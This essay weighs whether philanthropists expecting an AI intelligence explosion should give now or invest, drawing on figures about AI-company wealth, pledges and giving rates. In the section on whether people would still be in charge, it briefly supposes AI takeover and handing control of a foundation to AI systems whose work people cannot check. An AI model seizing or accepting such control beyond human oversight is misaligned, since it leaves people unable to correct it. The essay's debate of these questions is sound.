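Oscar D based his suggestion that AI investments might return 50% to 100% a year on the recent record of a few hedge funds that bet on AI. Most of these funds admit only very wealthy investors. In the same exchange with Dickens, he gave a second argument that doesn't rely on past performance. If AI, robotics, chips and their supply chains make up about 3% of the world's capital today and will make up nearly all of it after an intelligence explosion, someone who simply owned a slice of those industries would make about 30 times her money over a decade, or roughly 40% a year.

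The thirtyfold figure overstates the return to today's shareholders. The industries would grow partly by raising money from new investors, who would then own part of them. If these investors owned half of the industries at the end of the decade, the return to today's shareholders would fall to about fifteenfold. The explosion may also not happen. With a 25% chance of a thirtyfold return and a 75% chance of losing half, the average return is about eightfold. A donor who is saving specifically for an explosion can still use the thirtyfold figure, because that is the return she would have to spend if one happened, but she would have a 75% chance of ending up with half of what she could have given.

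Dickens replied to Oscar D that anyone who extrapolates from history should use the long-run return on shares, about 5% a year, and anyone who expects a higher return has to explain why other investors haven't already bid up the price. He cited research which found that shares that do particularly well for three to five years tend to lag the market afterwards, and that successful mutual funds tend to return to average. He accepted that AI shares might still be a good investment. His objection also applies to the investors with inside-view forecasts whose profits impressed MacAskill in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

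Interest rates are a useful check on what investors expect. According to Trammell, rates rise when people expect to get richer, and if γ is 1.5, expected consumption growth of 20% a year would add thirty percentage points. No rich country's government has to offer savers anything like 30% above inflation, so investors as a whole evidently don't expect explosive growth to enrich them soon, though they might give it a small chance or expect it to enrich only a few people. If they are right, the donor will wait a long time for her returns, but if they are wrong, she can profit by anticipating the growth they don't expect.

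Even a donor who does know better than the market could pick the wrong asset. A sudden rise in interest rates lowers the value of distant profits, which make up much of the price of AI shares. Competition might also pass most of the gains to customers.

Anthropic's shares show how large recent returns have been and why they would be hard to repeat. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. It went public on 19 November. The following Tuesday its shares were below the offer price, but Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* still put its value at a little over $1 trillion, a nearly threefold gain in nine months. A hundredfold gain from there would make the company worth about as much as the world economy now produces in a year. A tenfold gain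 is easier to imagine, but much of the rise that would have made a donor rich has already happened.

### Everyone else's money grows too

Manifund accepts that AI investments may do extremely well, but points out that other donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own them. In its example, a donor can give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until she has $10 billion. Another $100 billion a year from other donors is not yet available, but it is all in AI shares and also grows tenfold. If she waits, her $10 billion is added to $1 trillion a year of other people's giving, and her share falls from 50% to about 1%.

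Manifund assumes that impact is proportional to this share. The logarithmic assumption used earlier, where γ is 1, is even less favourable to waiting. Under it, adding $1 billion to $1 billion does about 70 times as much good as adding $10 billion to $1 trillion, so the later opportunities would have to be about 70 times as good for waiting to match giving now.

But nearly all of that loss comes from the new $100 billion a year, not from the growth in everyone's shares. If the only other money were the $1 billion that people give today, and it grew tenfold too, the donor would still provide half of the total and would lose nothing by waiting. The loss therefore depends on how much new money arrives, how much of it goes to the causes she cares about, and how quickly its owners spend it.

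Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, and thought it reasonable to assume that they would spend about 10% a year. He warned that both numbers depend on the value of two volatile companies.

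The political theorist Rob Reich, who debated Berger at the same event, thought the figure might be far too high or far too low. Rich people in earlier waves of new wealth gave away only about 1% to 1.5% of their assets a year, which would mean $4 billion to $6 billion a year from assets of $400 billion. At the upper end, he imagined $50 billion or even $100 billion a year. Manifund's example therefore takes the top of the range and multiplies it by ten, which is more than the roughly $600 billion that Americans now give to charity each year.

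The table repeats the calculation for other amounts. In every row, the donor can add $1 billion either to $1 billion now or to $10 billion later, and returns are logarithmic.

| Other giving to the same causes later | Donor's share of the total | How good later opportunities must be, compared with today's |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion a year | 71% | 0.55 times as good |
| $10 billion a year | 50% | Equally good |
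| $40 billion a year | 20% | 3 times as good |
| $400 billion a year | 2.4% | 28 times as good |
| $1 trillion a year | 1% | 70 times as good |

If new donors give $40 billion a year and only a tenth of it goes to her causes, waiting is better even if opportunities get somewhat worse. If their money also grows tenfold before they give it, waiting is better only if opportunities become three times as good. MacAskill and Davidson list crowding out by new money among the doubts about their own argument. It is a serious concern for a donor to AI safety, because people enriched by AI companies are especially likely to support that cause.

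### When will the new money arrive?

According to KSL, many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The seven founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares. Dagens PS reports an estimate of about $156 billion for all the commitments by the company and its staff, but notes that this is potential future value and that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable.

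MacAskill and Davidson worry about value drift during a long wait, and they discuss a remedy that these pledges lack. A donor could irrevocably hand control of the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. This would prevent her from later deciding to keep the money, but also from correcting a mistake in the constitution.

The founders' $112 billion also shows how far apart the two proposals are. Giving away 5% of it by the end of 2029 would mean finding grants worth less than $2 billion a year. Giving away 30% to 50% would mean between $11 billion and $19 billion a year, more than the Gates Foundation, the largest philanthropic spender in the United States, gives now. (Berger equates $40 billion a year with about five Gates Foundations.)

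Big funders have begun to respond, at very different speeds. Berger said that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster now that so much other money is coming. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, saying it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". The OpenAI Foundation, which holds roughly half of the $400 billion, has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, or about 0.5% of its assets.

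Much of the rest may wait because donors haven't decided what to do with it. Reich complained in Asterisk that wealth advisers are urging Anthropic's newly rich employees to put their money in donor-advised funds until they have a strategy. Berger thought that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average, well above the minimum for foundations. Reich replied that the industry publishes no accounts for individual funds, so the average could include some people who empty theirs within a few years and others who leave the money there for life. If many of these donors hold AI shares and put off deciding until an explosion is obviously under way, Manifund's crowd of donors will arrive exactly when MacAskill wants large donors to spend.

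### Would people still be in charge?

Carol N (2026) posted Manifund's reply on the EA Forum, where a commenter quoted Zvi Mowshowitz's much harsher verdict that MacAskill's position was "bonkers". Mowshowitz argued that by the time the donor wants to spend, everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost, or humanity will be winning, in which case funding will be abundant and the best opportunities will be gone. He added that investing in AI may speed up what the donor is worried about. This concern applies more to a large donor who buys new shares from an AI company than to someone who buys existing shares on the stock market, since only the purchase of new shares gives the company money to spend.

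Mowshowitz leaves out a period in which AI systems can do most research and people still control what happens. The argument for saving depends on how likely such a period is and how long it lasts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it will last long enough for the donor to spend her money, and that the money is useless otherwise. With a tenfold return, each dollar she saves gives her an expected two dollars to spend in that period, so saving is better if a dollar does more than half as much good then as it does now. If the return is only threefold, a dollar has to do more than about 1.7 times as much good then as now.

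The commenter also noted that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the conversation. Carol N suggested this is because he believes that the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so reaching one of the best may matter more than avoiding extinction. His estimates with Mia Taylor support this reading, because he gave a future without an AI takeover only a 4% to 7% chance of also avoiding the other large failures. A donor who shares this view has more reason to save, since she may see how to influence the long-run outcome only once the explosion has started. The argument gives very little reason to save to a donor whose main aim is to prevent a takeover.

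Manifund makes a related objection about control. MacAskill had suggested that a donor could even let an aligned AI run her foundation. Manifund replied that waiting for more capable AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather spend money while people still have some power, and expand the use of today's AI for good purposes.

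The objection is strongest when the money is for alignment. If a donor can trust an AI system to run her foundation, somebody has already solved much of the problem she was saving for. If she can't trust it, she needs people to check its work. AI research that people can check easily would still be useful to her, but people would again be the bottleneck. Saving makes more sense for problems that remain once AI systems are trustworthy, such as how to share power or wealth.

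Reich drew the opposite conclusion from the wealth that MacAskill expects AI to create. He argued that if AGI brings abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may still need charity, so people who expect this ought to give quickly. MacAskill and Davidson also ask whether a richer world would offer worse opportunities. Reich is probably right about global poverty. It is less clear that abundance would make AI safer or prevent a small group from seizing power, so a longtermist can expect a rich world and still save.

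### How much must happen first?

MacAskill wants donors to keep giving before the explosion. Manifund quotes him as saying he would take today's good opportunities, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also divides philanthropy into ordinary giving, investing to give more later, and spending now so that a donor can give faster and more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks the last kind will often look best.

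A simple calculation shows how useful it would have to be. If a donor spends a fraction f of her money on preparation and saves the rest, the preparation pays for itself when it makes the remaining money more effective by at least

f / (1 − f).

To break even, spending 5% of the money on preparation has to make the rest about 5% more effective, spending 30% has to make it 43% more effective, and spending 50% has to double its effect. The investment return doesn't change these thresholds, because the money spent on preparation would have grown at the same rate as the rest. A high return is therefore no argument against preparation, but it is an argument against ordinary giving, which has to do as much good now as ten or a hundred times the money would do later.

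Manifund thinks ordinary giving and preparation are quite similar in practice. A grant to a new organisation does some good immediately. It also gives the organisation time to work out what to do, build trust among its staff and earn a reputation with outsiders, and it shows donors which kinds of grant succeed. Both organisations and donors need calendar time for this.

Suppose a new organisation can at most triple its budget each year. If it starts with $1 million in 2027, it can use $27 million in 2030, while one that starts with the same amount in 2029 can use only $3 million. A donor who wants to be able to grant $2.7 billion in 2030 would need a hundred organisations that started in 2027, and she would have spent $1.3 billion on them by the end of 2029. If she began with $10 billion, that is 13% of her money, between MacAskill's figure and Manifund's. But if the rest has grown tenfold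 by 2030, she will have $87 billion, and the organisations will be able to use about 3% of it that year.

AI labour might solve this by allowing an organisation to grow from $9 million to $900 million in a year, in which case she would need only a few such organisations. MacAskill worries that it might not. According to Forethought, he thinks the whole argument could fail if people can learn to give well on a large scale only through real-world attempts, each of which must finish before the next begins. More AI thinking would not shorten that process. He and Davidson also mention that spending too much can attract grifters or distort a field. That danger is greatest for a donor who keeps 95% of her money for a period that may last only a year or two.

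Some preparation is physical. The commenter who quoted Mowshowitz gave the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wanted such work to finish well before AGI because he expected the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approached. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, is already preparing for a surge in donations. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, and KSL reports that GiveDirectly raised investment this year for a supply chain that could provide many more of them. Spending a few million dollars on phones could let the charity use a much larger sum later, and MacAskill and Manifund both favour this kind of spending.

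They disagree more about how much of today's ordinary giving is worth doing. Manifund says donors have better options than giving an extra few hundred million dollars a year to charities that reduce existential risk. Its main example is American politics, since wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion and it expected $20 billion of spending on the 2026 elections. But if impact is proportional to a donor's share of the total, as Manifund assumes elsewhere, $100 million would have bought half a per cent of the impact of that spending. Manifund also suggested, more playfully, buying Hampshire College or giving $100 million to its own programme, which lets individuals award grants on their own judgement. These ideas show that a donor can spend a few hundred million dollars quickly, but they don't show that the money would be well spent.

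### Small donors

Large donors have a reason to wait that small donors lack. If AI safety has room for only another $300 million in good grants this year, a donor with $10 billion will run out of them after spending 3% of her money, while a donor with $20,000 can give it all to one of the best. The small donor may also be unable to invest in the funds that have earned the highest returns, and she could do little to exploit a brief period of bargains.

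The expected increase in funding strengthens her reasons to give early. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, reasoned that if the charities he cares about will receive a lot of money in 2026, his own dollars are worth more before then. Transformer reports that he expected to give accordingly. If large donors take MacAskill's advice and hold back until the explosion, good projects will remain short of money for longer, and early gifts from small donors will be worth still more.

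Small donors can also provide money that large ones can't easily replace. American law limits what one person may give directly to a candidate, so a campaign gains more from a thousand modest donors than from one billionaire. Charities that receive tax-deductible gifts can do only limited lobbying, but donors willing to forgo the deduction can fund more. An organisation that evaluates AI companies has good reason to avoid money that came from them, which rules out much of the new wealth.

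A small donor's most ambitious hope is to seed a project that a big funder later expands. Suppose she pays $50,000 to start one that has a 10% chance of later getting $5 million from a foundation. She shouldn't take credit for the whole $5 million, because the foundation would otherwise have given it to something else. If the new project is 20% better than that alternative, her gift has an expected value equivalent to $100,000 of the foundation's ordinary grants, plus the value of the project's early work. If it is only 5% better, the $100,000 falls to $25,000. She therefore needs to find projects clearly better than what the foundation would fund without her.
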